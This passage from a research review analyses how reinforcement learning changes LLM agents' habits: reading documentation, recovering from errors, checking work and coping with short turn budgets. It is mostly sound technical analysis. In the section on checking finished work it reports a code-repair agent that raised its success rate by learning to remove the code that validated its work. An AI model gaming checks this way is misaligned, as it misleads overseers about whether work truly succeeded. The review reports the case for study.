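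This would explain why the fine-tuned model did so much worse than the base model. The base model could react somewhat to feedback, and training on flawless programs weakened that ability. On Test-Challenge, where memorised solutions are even less useful, the fine-tuned model completed less than 1% of tasks.

### Imitating its own successes

The other two imitation methods train the model on its own rollouts. In rejection sampling, the model attempts the training tasks, and the researchers fine-tune it on the successful rollouts. Expert iteration repeats this cycle, using the improved model to generate the rollouts for each new round.

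These rollouts avoid both of the solution programs' problems. The agent had to discover every fact it used, so the examples include its lookups and queries. Some also include a failed call followed by a repair. Rejection sampling raised the completion rate on Test-Normal from 39.2% to 47.9%, and expert iteration raised it to 58.3%. Expert iteration achieved about 60% of LOOP's improvement on those tasks.

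Filtering for successful rollouts can make a habit somewhat more common after one round and dominant after several. Suppose that half of a model's rollouts include a documentation lookup, and that these succeed 50% of the time, while the others succeed 30% of the time. Then 62.5% of the successful rollouts include a lookup. If fine-tuning made the model reproduce that share exactly and left the two success rates unchanged, a second round would raise the share to 74% and a third to 82%.

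So other kinds of training besides reinforcement learning can make lookups more widespread in an agent's behaviour. The same scoring program chose the successful rollouts for expert iteration and supplied LOOP's reward. Expert iteration ignores failed rollouts, whereas LOOP makes the actions in a failed rollout less probable if it scored below the others.

But using failed rollouts does not guarantee a better result. GRPO also uses them, and it scored about the same as expert iteration on Test-Normal (58.0%), though it did better on Test-Challenge (39.5% against 32.8%). LOOP's lead over expert iteration therefore depends partly on details of the algorithm, such as not dividing the advantages by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the value of learning from mistakes.

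It would help to know how often the agent trained by expert iteration read documentation and how often it gave up. If its lookups had increased as much as LOOP's, something other than more frequent lookups would have to explain LOOP's 13-point lead.

### A hundred attempts at one task

With only 72 training tasks, an agent could memorise a sequence of API calls for each one. But when Chen and colleagues generated 100 rollouts of a single task, their agent approached it in many different ways.

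An agent that had memorised one script would produce nearly the same rollout each time. Varied rollouts also help training, because nearly identical attempts tend to get identical scores, which provide no signal. Trying several routes exposes the agent to more functions and more kinds of error than the number of tasks suggests.

However, an agent can vary the order of its calls and still have memorised the functions it uses most. The result also comes from a single task, and other tasks may allow fewer routes to a solution.

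### What the prompt already asked for

Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that the agent "learns to consult the API documentation". The base model already made three lookups per rollout, probably partly because of the prompt, so the habit did not begin with training.

Chen and colleagues did not publish their prompt, but their transcripts begin with the last line of the AppWorld prompt used in *Neural Agent Compiler* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of when agents should wait for more information before acting. The Apple team therefore probably used the same prompt or a close variant.

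Several papers print versions of this prompt. The version in *Agentic Context Engineering* includes instructions to always look at a function's specification before calling it, to write only one chunk of code in each step, and to use the phone app for information about friends and family. The version used by Yan and colleagues also includes the first two instructions.

The prompt also demonstrates lookups. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) reports that AppWorld's instruction is 12,396 characters long because it contains a complete worked example. In the example, a user asks how many playlists are in their Spotify library. The agent lists Spotify's functions and reads the documentation for `login`. It finds the password in the list of the user's accounts, logs in, and then reads the documentation for `show_playlist_library`. The same example appears in the template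 printed in *PEARL* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for assigning credit to individual decisions.

If the Apple agent had this prompt, three of the six behavioural changes look different:

- **Documentation lookups.** The base model had an instruction to read documentation and an example of an agent doing so. Training made it follow the instruction more often.
- **Several code cells at once.** The instruction to write one chunk of code per step forbids this directly. The base model broke the rule in 8% of turns and the trained model in 1.3%.
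- **Placeholder values.** The Spotify password in the worked example is `dummy_spotify_pass`. Some of the base model's uses of "dummy" may therefore be copies from the example. Copying an old password is still a mistake, but it differs from inventing one.

The early agent's assumption about Venmo friends would also have gone against its instructions, which pointed to the phone app.

Assuming that the base model and the trained model received the same prompt, the prompt cannot explain the change. A worked example is also not enough to make an agent competent. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B completed 8.9% of Test-Normal tasks before training, although its prompt contained the Spotify example. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it completed 52.4%. But the prompt does explain how the habit first appeared. An instruction with a demonstration is an easy way to get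 a habit into the rollouts, where a reward can strengthen it.

Recovery from errors is more likely to be a habit the agent developed without being told. The eight key instructions in *Agentic Context Engineering* do not mention failed calls. The closest is a warning to make sure everything works before an irreversible change. A fall in the give-up rate is therefore harder to explain as the agent following its instructions more closely.

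### Problems with the counts

The give-up rate also has a weakness: when a turn produces an error, it counts every function in that turn as failed, including those that ran correctly. Suppose the agent writes code that logs in, lists the user's payment requests and sends a reminder, all in one turn. The first two calls work, but the reminder fails because a parameter has the wrong name. In the next turn, the agent corrects the name and sends the reminder. It has no reason to log in or fetch the list again, because the results are still stored in the interpreter.

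The measure counts the reminder as recovered and the other two functions as abandoned, so the give-up rate for this sequence is two in three, even though the agent completed everything it set out to do. If the agent had made each call in a separate turn, only the reminder would have counted as failed, and the rate would have been zero.

An agent can therefore lower its measured give-up rate just by putting less code into each turn, and the trained agent did write fewer turns with several cells. This change is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because such turns made up only 8% of the base model's turns, while roughly 23% of its turns produced an error. Even if every turn with several cells had failed, they would be only about a third of the failed turns. But a single long cell can also contain many calls, so the rate would fall further if the trained agent also wrote shorter cells. A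 better measure would track only the function that caused the error.

The trained agent also made fewer mistakes, and those that remained may have been of a different kind. If training eliminated calls to non-existent functions and left mainly missing logins, the remaining errors could be easier to fix, and the give-up rate would fall even if the agent had become no more persistent. To rule this out, researchers would have to test both models on the same failed call.

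The error rate has a similar problem because it is an average over turns. Additional lookups rarely fail, so they lower the rate, but only slightly. An untrained agent tested in *Agentic Context Engineering* used about 15 turns per AppWorld task, which would mean about 3.5 errors at 0.23 errors per turn. Adding 1.7 lookups without errors would reduce the rate only to 0.21, far above the trained agent's 0.082. Splitting the same code across more turns could lower the rate more. With twice as many turns and the same mistakes, it would halve.

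Lookups raise the opposite concern because they are counted over the whole rollout. An agent that gets stuck at login has no reason to read about the functions it would need later. Suppose both models read the documentation for 60% of the functions they used, but the base model used 5 functions per task and the trained model used 7.8 because it got further. They would make the observed 3.0 and 4.7 lookups while approaching new functions in the same way. The share of functions that the agent looked up before first calling them would measure the habit of reading documentation more directly.

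### How much of the gain came from reading

Even if the agent did become more diligent, the study does not show how much this contributed to its score, because training changed many things at once. The agent may also have learned the exact names of common functions, better ways to process long lists, or facts such as where to find the roommates. Any of these could have raised the completion rate independently of the increase in lookups.

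The agent's completion rate more than doubled on Test-Challenge, which includes apps that were absent from training. It could not have memorised those apps' functions, so some of what it learned must apply to unfamiliar software. Reading documentation fits that description well, but so do writing shorter pieces of code and persisting after errors.

Chen and colleagues did not test the trained agent with documentation lookups blocked, which would be simple to do by having the environment return an error whenever the agent called `show_api_doc`. If the completion rate fell from 71% to near the base model's 39%, the gain would depend heavily on reading documentation. If it fell only to 65%, the agent would already know what it needed or have other ways to find it out. The result would still need careful interpretation, because an agent that has come to rely on documentation may do badly without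 it. For a fair comparison, lookups would also have to be blocked for the base model.

The reverse experiment would give the base model the documentation for every function a task requires, so that it had nothing to look up. *Agentic Context Engineering* took a related approach with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1. It collected advice from earlier attempts at AppWorld tasks and added it to the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. The completion rate on Test-Normal rose from 63.7% to 76.2%. Missing information therefore causes a substantial share of an untrained agent's failures, although the advice covered strategy as well as how to call functions. If Qwen2.5-32B still failed with all the relevant documentation in its prompt, its remaining failures would have to come from how it used the information.

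## Behaviour counts from other trained agents

The increase in documentation lookups and the drop in abandoned calls on AppWorld were measured in a single agent. Several other teams have compared their agents' behaviour before and after reinforcement learning in software repair, office work and document search. They did not count lookups of API documentation. The closest behaviour they recorded is how agents search for and read the material a task depends on. They also measured how agents check finished work, write calls in a valid format, and recover from failed commands.

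### Two coding and office agents

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to fix bugs in open-source software. The reward was 1 if the repaired code passed hidden tests and 0 otherwise. They trained the model separately in three harnesses. In one of these, OpenHands SDK, the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, rose from 64.0% to 70.4%.

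For that run, they used fixed rules, not human or model judges, to scan the first and last 420 rollouts of training.

| Kind of behaviour | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Files explored before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |
| Gathering information | Rollouts that reproduce the bug before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Checking | Rollouts that read back an edited file | 73.6% | 98.1% |
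| Checking | Rollouts that run the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Call format | Malformed calls, as a share of all calls | 1.07% | 0.15% |
| Recovery | Rollouts with a failed command that still solve the task | 63.9% | 66.8% |

In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model of similar size for everyday office tasks, such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket. They fine-tuned it on 892 rollouts from a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning on 343 tasks. To see what reinforcement learning added, they compared 100 rollouts from before it with 100 from after. The earlier rollouts came from the fine-tuned model, so some of the habits in them may come from the stronger model's examples.

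### Gathering information

With training, the agent in LEGO-RL examined twice as many files before its first edit, and the share of attempts that edited the wrong file fell from 6.4% to 3.0% on the same 500 validation tasks. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *CodeMidas* that a coding agent explored more of the code as training went on, including on tasks unlike those it had practised.

In the office tasks, the agent could use a general-purpose command line (the shell) or tools dedicated to services such as email. After reinforcement learning, shell calls fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of all calls, and from 13.2% to 5.6% in successful rollouts. The agent used the shell more in failed rollouts even before training, and an outcome reward should discourage a habit that is more common in failures. However, some tasks may both require the shell and be harder, in which case avoiding it would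 not by itself lead to success.

Training can move an agent towards dedicated tools in one harness and away from them in another. In OpenHands SDK, the agent trained by Du and colleagues cut its use of the shell to inspect files from 20.1% of calls to 9.7%, and raised its use of a dedicated viewing command from 14.5% to 24.6%. In Claude Code, another of the three harnesses, the same model, trained on the same tasks, used dedicated file tools less (from 37.8% to 32.0%) and the shell slightly more. The count for one tool can therefore change even if the agent reads as much as before.

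In *DocAtlas*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about long documents. The model could search for relevant sections, read chosen pages, take notes and review them. The reward depended only on the final answer. After training, the model made 28.0% fewer searches and 28.3% more reading calls, while total calls rose by 10.5%. Its accuracy rose from 61.0% to 63.7%.

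Models that gathered more evidence did not always get better at recognising when evidence was missing. A larger model trained in the same way improved overall, from 61.6% to 64.4%, but its accuracy on questions that could not be answered from the document fell from 70.8% to 59.3%. The smaller model improved on these questions.

### When agents gather less

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *VERLTOOL*, trained agents for six kinds of task. An agent that wrote SQL database queries could run them before answering, but it ran them much less often after several dozen updates. By contrast, a web research agent searched far more as training continued.

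They think the SQL agent gradually memorised what simple queries would return, so running them added little. Search results are too long and varied to memorise. This fits the earlier prediction that a lookup becomes less common once the agent succeeds as often without it. But the SQL agent may instead have become better at writing queries, so trial runs had fewer mistakes to catch. Testing it on unfamiliar kinds of database could help separate the two explanations. If it relied on memorised results, it should do worse there unless it went back to running its queries.

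API documentation is like the SQL case in that a function's description stays the same from task to task. But the Apple agent's lookups doubled even on its training tasks, so memorisation had not replaced reading by the end of training.

An agent may also read less because it has learned a standard remedy. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained to fix LinkedIn software that would not build, meaning the code could not be turned into a working program. The base Qwen3-32B model typically found files, read them, wrote a fix and tried the build. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 71% of the agent's calls ran the build and 14% upgraded a dependency, an outside package the software relies on. About 80% of the problems in the data involved dependencies, so the agent could often try an upgrade without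 investigating first. In the environment used for reinforcement learning, its success rate on test problems rose from 17% to 24%.

Additional tool calls are not necessarily useful. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 turns of tool calls during training, more than the estimated maximum a correct answer should need.

### Checking finished work

In LEGO-RL, the share of rollouts in which the agent read back a file it had edited rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, one of the largest changes in behaviour. But rollouts also grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1, which gave the agent more chances to read back a file at least once. If it had done so at a constant rate per turn, the extra length alone would have raised the share to about 91%, so length could account for much of the increase but probably not all of it.

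For test runs, the same calculation predicts a rise from 85.0% to about 97%, more than the observed 93.6%. Longer rollouts could therefore explain that entire increase. The calculation is rough, partly because the checks themselves make rollouts longer.

Yu and colleagues measured the share of data-changing calls that the agent followed with a read from the same service, such as listing the user's tasks after creating one. This measure depends less on length, and it rose after reinforcement learning. It can still include reads that the agent needed for its next step and did not intend as checks.

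The document agent reviewed its notes 0.21 times per question after training, up from 0.05, a 320% increase from a very low base. The environment may have encouraged this. During training, once the agent had taken notes, the harness could replace the pages it had read with short placeholders, leaving the notes as its main record of those pages.

It is hard to tell when the LinkedIn agent was checking a fix and when it was trying a build again. Running a build normally tests a fix, but builds in that environment sometimes failed for unrelated reasons, and the agent learned to rerun them. A successful build also earned the reward. When Zhu and colleagues extended training to 3,000 steps, the success rate reached 65% because the agent had learned to remove the code that validated its work.

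In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes by comparing pairs of rollouts on identical tasks. Their agent, based on GLM 4.6, handled customer support for a simulated computer-parts shop. Another language model judged the agent's final response against criteria written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

In one task, the agent had to find orders placed within 30 days after a customer opened a support ticket. The untrained model compared the dates inconsistently, while the trained model compared them explicitly and kept only the orders in that window. Mehta and colleagues gave examples of such changes but did not count how often the changes occurred.

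The agent also improved on benchmarks it was not trained on. Its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks across 32 applications. It took 33.2 turns per Toolathlon task, up from 27.9, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more exploration and checking. An agent also takes more turns when it gets further into a task, so the increase alone is weak evidence of more checking.

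### More consistent success

In three of these studies, training raised the share of tasks the agent solved on every attempt more than it raised the share it solved at least once.

| Study | Attempts per task | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, training tasks | 8 | 83.2% → 87.9% | 28.3% → 39.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, ClawEval | 3 | 52.1% → 55.9% | 21.7% → 31.7% |
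| Mehta and colleagues, Toolathlon | 3 | 29.6% → 35.2% | 9.3% → 17.6% |

We would expect this if reward mainly strengthens things the agent already does sometimes. An agent that reads the right file in half of its attempts can already solve the task occasionally, and it would succeed more reliably if it read the file every time. However, the scores do not show which habits became more consistent, and better reasoning could produce the same pattern.

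### Call format

The rate of malformed calls in LEGO-RL fell to about a seventh of what it had been. At roughly one call per turn, that is a drop from about one malformed call in every two rollouts to one in every eight, even though the later rollouts were longer.

Call format should be relatively easy to learn from an outcome reward, because the rules are the same in every task, so the agent practises them in every rollout, and a mistake can have serious consequences. In the Codex harness used by Yu and colleagues, a call that cannot be parsed can end the session.

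A well-formed call can still name the wrong function or contain an invented value. In OpenThoughts-Agent, for instance, a slightly larger share of the terminal agent's calls failed after training. The Corecraft agent's BFCL scores are some evidence of improvement beyond format. They rose from 91.0% to 95.5% on tasks that require several calls at once, and from 91.5% to 93.5% on simple tasks.

### Recovery from failed commands

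Recovery changed least in LEGO-RL. Among rollouts with at least one failed command, the share that solved the task rose by only 2.9 percentage points. Even if all 420 rollouts in each sample had included a failure, the margin of error would be about six points either way, so the data are compatible with no improvement or a fairly large one.

The measure also counts a rollout with one failed command the same as a rollout with ten. Suppose that affected rollouts contained two failures early in training and four late in training, because they had become longer, and that the agent solved a task whenever it recovered from every failure. The observed success rates, which barely changed, would then imply that the agent recovered from 80% of individual failures at the start and 90% at the end, halving the share it failed to recover from.

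AppWorld's give-up rate, which instead counts individual calls, fell by two-thirds. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a trained model and the base model from identical failures. The trained model corrected 41.4% of failed BFCL calls on its next action, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

The office agent improved at recovery, but recovery remained the weakest of the five abilities that Yu and colleagues measured. This is partly because their measure, like LEGO-RL's, counts a recovery only if the agent solves the whole task after a failed command. Reading back a change, by contrast, requires only one further call. In the Codex harness, the trained agent solved only 32.5% of tasks overall, so it was unlikely to score much higher on tasks where a command had failed. A low recovery score therefore does not necessarily mean that the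 agent responds poorly to error messages.

Persistence can also become unproductive. On the LEGO-RL validation tasks, the share of attempts that used up their budget repeating the same pattern without progress rose from 1.6% to 5.4% (from about 8 tasks to 27). Over the same period, the share that ended without any edit fell from 1.6% to 0.8%.

None of these measures covers mistakes that produce no error message. Mehta and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 trying to find all of a product's November orders. The search tool returned its maximum of ten results, which went back only to November 18, and the model treated them as the complete list. No command failed, so a count of recoveries would omit this mistake.

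### Different tasks before and after

The samples from the start and end of training may also differ in their tasks. The LEGO-RL agent attempted each task eight times, so a sample of 420 rollouts could cover as few as 53 of its 2,699 training tasks. If the last sample happened to include larger programs, the agent might have opened more files for that reason. The validation results are more reliable in this respect because they use the same 500 tasks each time.

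The tasks a model fails can change during training, even when the set of tasks is fixed. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examined models that could zoom in on parts of an image. It measured how often the tool corrected questions that a model got wrong without it. For one model, Qwen3-VL, this rate stayed flat during training. But the model also learned to answer more questions without the tool, which left a smaller and harder set of failures. The flat rate could therefore hide an improvement in tool use.

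The same problem affects comparisons between rollouts with and without tool use. Hu and colleagues caution that models may use tools on different questions, so the success rate of tool-using rollouts does not measure how much the tool helped. Ye and colleagues found that coding rollouts succeeded more often when the agent wrote its own checks. The checks may have caught mistakes, but an agent with a nearly finished solution also has more reason to test it.

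Removing a tool gives more direct evidence of its value. When Wei and colleagues prevented GPT-5.4 from reviewing its notes, its accuracy on document questions fell from 71.4% to about 68%. GPT-5.4 made only 0.20 reviews per question, so roughly one review in six would have to turn a wrong answer into a right one to account for the drop. The experiment used GPT-5.4 without further training, so it doesn't show how much the small model gained from the extra reviews it learned to make.

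## Trained and untrained models compared in the same situation

An agent's early choices affect which situations it faces later. If training teaches an agent to log in to the right app first, fewer of its later calls will fail, and most counts over whole rollouts will improve even if the agent handles failures no better than before.

Suppose a model picks a good next action 80% of the time when a task is going well and 40% of the time after something has gone wrong. If half of an untrained agent's turns come after something has gone wrong, it chooses well 60% of the time overall. If only a fifth of a trained agent's turns do, it chooses well 72% of the time, even though it is no better in either situation. The overall rate can also understate improvement, because an agent that gets further into hard tasks meets harder problems.

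Researchers can remove this bias by stopping a rollout partway, giving both models the same history, and comparing what each does next. Kejian Zhu and colleagues did this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, the 2026 study that reported the BFCL correction rates. They trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, mainly with GRPO and an outcome reward, and used the 4-billion-parameter version for their main comparisons of single actions.

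### Sixteen next actions from the same point

Comparing single actions requires a way to score them, which most agent tasks lack. The team chose two tasks that have one. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal while avoiding holes. A program can calculate the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards, and every extra move on the way to the goal lowers the value by 5%. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent has up to ten turns to submit a program, see its unit test results, and revise it. The score for each submission is the share of tests it passes.

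Half of the test states came from the trained model's rollouts and half from the base model's. At each state, the team sampled 16 next actions from each model and compared the average scores. The trained model scored higher at only 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT states and 42.8% of FrozenLake states. Its average score was no higher than the base model's, yet it completed more tasks when it had enough turns.

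Part of the explanation may be that these scores and the reward measure different things. In FrozenLake, an agent that steps away from the goal and back loses almost 10% of the move's value, but it loses no reward if it still arrives within its 70 turns. In DeepCoder-MT, a submission that fails most of its tests scores badly even if the feedback leads the agent to the solution.

A documentation lookup would score poorly by either standard. It completes no part of the task itself, and a score that assumes perfect play afterwards gives it no credit for improving later calls, because those calls are already assumed to be perfect. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether the reward improves an agent's decisions about when to read.

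### After an injected mistake

The team then created mistakes to test error states, the points immediately after a mistake. In FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the resulting state if it was further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, alter the agent's program and kept the altered version if it passed fewer tests. They also let both models continue from the same error states to see how often each finished the task.

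| Comparison | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model chose better, all types | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| States where the trained model chose better, after a mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks the base model completed after a mistake | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks the trained model completed after a mistake | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The reversal in the choice of next action is good evidence that training helped specifically after mistakes. The completion rates are weaker evidence, because the trained model might also do better when continuing from points without a mistake. Running both models from each state, with and without the injected mistake, would show how much of the gap in completion rates is due to recovery.

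Kejian Zhu and colleagues describe both kinds of injected mistake as proxies for an error state, not strict definitions of one. A random move leaves the agent on a square it might also have reached by a sensible route. The trained model's advantage after a random move may come from how it responds to a history containing a bad move, or from the squares that bad moves lead to. Testing both models on the same square with different histories would separate these explanations.

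### Repairing a failed function call

The BFCL test is closer to the work of an API-calling agent, and its mistakes occurred naturally. The team collected 191 partial rollouts that contained a faulty tool call, 100 from the base model and 91 from the trained model. Each model took one action from each of these points. The trained model corrected 41.4% of the calls (about 79), while the base model corrected 27.2% (about 52). If we treat the calls as independent, the margin of error on that 14-point gap is about nine points either way, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

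In the team's published example, a call had failed because it included an argument the function did not support. The trained model removed the argument, whereas the base model repeated the error.

In the AppWorld study, the trained Apple agent may have given up less often only because its remaining errors were easier to fix. On BFCL, the trained and untrained models faced the same errors, and the trained one still repaired more of them. This makes it more plausible that the Apple agent also got better at recovering from errors, but doesn't prove it, because the BFCL result comes from a different model and benchmark.

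The test also allows only one action. After its failed contact search, the Apple agent read two pages of documentation and logged in before it repeated the call. That successful recovery would count as a failure under the BFCL measure. The 41.4% therefore excludes recoveries that require reading documentation first.

### An advantage that appears late

The team grouped states by how far into a rollout they occurred. In early states, the trained model did no better than the base model, and sometimes worse. The gap narrowed in later states, and then the trained model did better.

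This could reflect the trained model's better recovery from errors, because longer rollouts are more likely to contain a mistake and the easy tasks have already finished. The trained model may instead have become better at using a long history. Comparing late states that follow a mistake with late states that do not would help distinguish these explanations.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's earlier errors can help it recover from later ones. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made in desktop and web tasks. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The agents may have reused a remedy that had just worked. But some types of error are also easier to fix than others, and an agent that has fixed one error of an easy type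 is likely to fix the next even if it learned nothing in between.

### Better rollouts from slightly worse actions

Single-action scores fell gradually. During training, the team repeatedly tested the model on the same 512 states, sampling eight next actions at each. On DeepCoder-MT, the average single-action score fell by 0.097 while the average rollout reward rose by 0.331.

All 512 states came from the base model's rollouts. Over training, the model would have reached many of them less often, so part of the decline may have occurred in situations it had learned to avoid. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the trained model also had no advantage in the test where half the states came from its own rollouts.

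A model can finish more tasks despite worse first attempts if it becomes better at revising them. Suppose one programming agent solves 30% of tasks with its first submission and 5% of the remaining tasks with each revision, while another solves only 20% at first but 10% of the remainder with each revision. After three turns, the first agent is slightly ahead, at 37% against 35%. After ten turns, it is well behind, at 56% against 69%. An outcome reward given after ten turns therefore favours the agent that revises better.

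Reinforcement learning can improve a model's actions. The team also trained models with GiGPO, an algorithm that compares what different rollouts did from the same state and gives extra credit to the actions that led to better results. In FrozenLake, where rollouts often pass through the same squares, GiGPO improved the model's choices both in general and after mistakes. In DeepCoder-MT, two rollouts rarely contain the same program, so the algorithm has little to compare, and the trained model's actions were again not consistently better.

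### When turns run short

If training mainly improves what an agent does after a poor start, it should help less when the agent has no time to correct its mistakes. Kejian Zhu and colleagues tested this by limiting the number of turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of eight rollouts for the 4-billion-parameter model, so success in a single attempt would be lower.

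| Task and training | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT, base model | 34.0 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| DeepCoder-MT, GRPO | 29.2 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT, BudgetMix | 38.1 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| BFCL, base model | 3.0 | 15.6 | 21.2 | 26.4 |
| BFCL, GRPO | 2.5 | 17.6 | 27.0 | 30.2 |
| BFCL, BudgetMix | 8.5 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 30.8 |

On DeepCoder-MT, the model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 10.7 points higher than the base model at the full budget but 4.8 points lower at a quarter of it. The trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 9.7 points higher than its base model at the full budget but 11.3 points lower at a quarter.

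A short budget makes some tasks impossible, which could hide one model's advantage over the other. This does not explain the DeepCoder-MT result, because a single correct submission solves any of its tasks. On BFCL, some tasks require more calls than the smallest budget allows, but both models scored well below the maximum still possible.

The prompt gave the agents the maximum number of turns and how many remained, so information about the cut-off was available to them. However, every task in ordinary training started with the full budget of turns, so the model had never practised starting with only a few. It may have followed a plan suited to a longer attempt.

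The pattern has exceptions. On FrozenLake, a model trained with PPO led the base model at every budget, even at a quarter of the turns, where it led by 8.2 points. On AppWorld, the gap narrowed when Pu and colleagues raised the limit from 50 turns to 100 and nearly doubled the context length. The base model's completion rate on Test-Normal rose from 22.8% to 32.4%, and the trained model's from 79.5% to 83.2%. The trained model had less room to improve, and 50 turns may already have been enough for most of its recoveries.

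### Training with a mixture of budgets

BudgetMix, the remedy that Kejian Zhu and colleagues propose, changes only the number of turns allowed in training. For each task, it picks a budget at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the maximum, and states it in the prompt. The rollouts that GRPO compares all have the same budget, so none gains an advantage from having more turns. A rollout that runs out of turns without success gets zero reward.

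An agent with few turns can earn the reward only if its early actions are good, while one with many turns can still benefit from repairing mistakes. On DeepCoder-MT, BudgetMix reached 61.2% at the full turn budget and 38.1% at a quarter of it, where it beat both the base model and ordinary training. Across four tasks, two model sizes and three algorithms, BudgetMix scored an average of 7.5 points higher than full-budget training at a quarter of the turns. At the full budget, most of its results were slightly higher and a few were slightly lower.

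Models trained with BudgetMix also chose better single actions than the base model at ordinary matched states, and their action scores stayed level or rose slightly during training. This supports the view that the earlier models made weaker first attempts because their budgets were generous.

Scoring each step directly worked only where the scores were reliable. Exact move values helped a FrozenLake agent under tight budgets. On BFCL, where no exact values exist, a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated each action from 0 to 10, but its ratings were not consistently useful.

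It is unclear whether BudgetMix would increase or reduce documentation lookups. A failed guess uses up a larger share of a tight budget, which favours reading first, but reading also takes turns. In the earlier five-call example, guessing and then repairing took slightly fewer turns than always reading first. An agent trained with a tight budget could therefore learn to skip documentation in an environment where every mistake produces an error. Counting lookups in AppWorld after both kinds of training would show which effect is stronger.

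### New abilities or more reliable ones

A trained model may complete more tasks because it has learned to do something new, or because it now does more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these by giving each model many attempts at each task and measuring pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If training only improves reliability, the base model should catch up as *k* grows.

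Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems than base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than the trained model when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts.

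Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was correctly reasoned, so lucky guesses do not explain the base model's success. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. They concluded that training had made the model more likely to produce some solutions it could already produce, and less likely to produce others. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes trained models as still largely bound by the limits of their base models.

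Yue and colleagues suggested that they may have seen no new abilities partly because these problems involved no interaction with an environment. Interaction gives an agent information that is not in the model, and the agent can use one result to decide what to ask next. If a question requires two searches, and the second depends on what the first returns, an agent allowed only one search per attempt will rarely answer it, however often it tries.

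In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of turns in each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 200 questions that it could research with one search tool, and tested it on 100 questions that required two dependent searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81% of the questions and the base model 77%. With a single attempt, the trained model solved 33.5% and the base model 36.3%.

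They interpret this as an expansion of what the agent can do, but the evidence is weak. The trained model solved five questions that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems without the search tool, where training had no overall effect, each model solved three that the other did not.

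A model that solves a question in 1% of attempts will still fail all 64 about half the time, so 64 failures do not prove that a model cannot solve a question. Zhai and colleagues' own explanation is close to the reliability view, since they describe training as shifting probability towards strategies that the base model already had. On the five gained questions, the base model typically made a good first search but failed to use the result, for example by rephrasing the question or picking out the wrong name. The trained model copied the right name into its next search.

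The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on example solutions to the same 200 questions, solved 73 of the test questions. Nine questions were solved only by the reinforcement-trained copy and one only by the fine-tuned copy. Every search in the examples used the exact title of a correct paragraph, taken from the dataset's annotations. Like AppWorld's solution programs, the examples didn't show how to find the needed information or recover from a poor search.

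Kejian Zhu and colleagues found a clearer gap, with trained models staying ahead of base models on all four main benchmarks with up to 128 attempts. On AppWorld, the model trained by Pu and colleagues likewise completed more tasks in one attempt than its base model completed at least once in four attempts.

On long tasks, even a lead of this kind can come from greater reliability. Suppose a task requires 40 decisions, and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It would complete about one rollout in 7,500, so 128 attempts would probably all fail. A model that gets each decision right 95% of the time would complete 13% of its rollouts. It would appear to have gained a new ability, though the base model could already make every required decision correctly.

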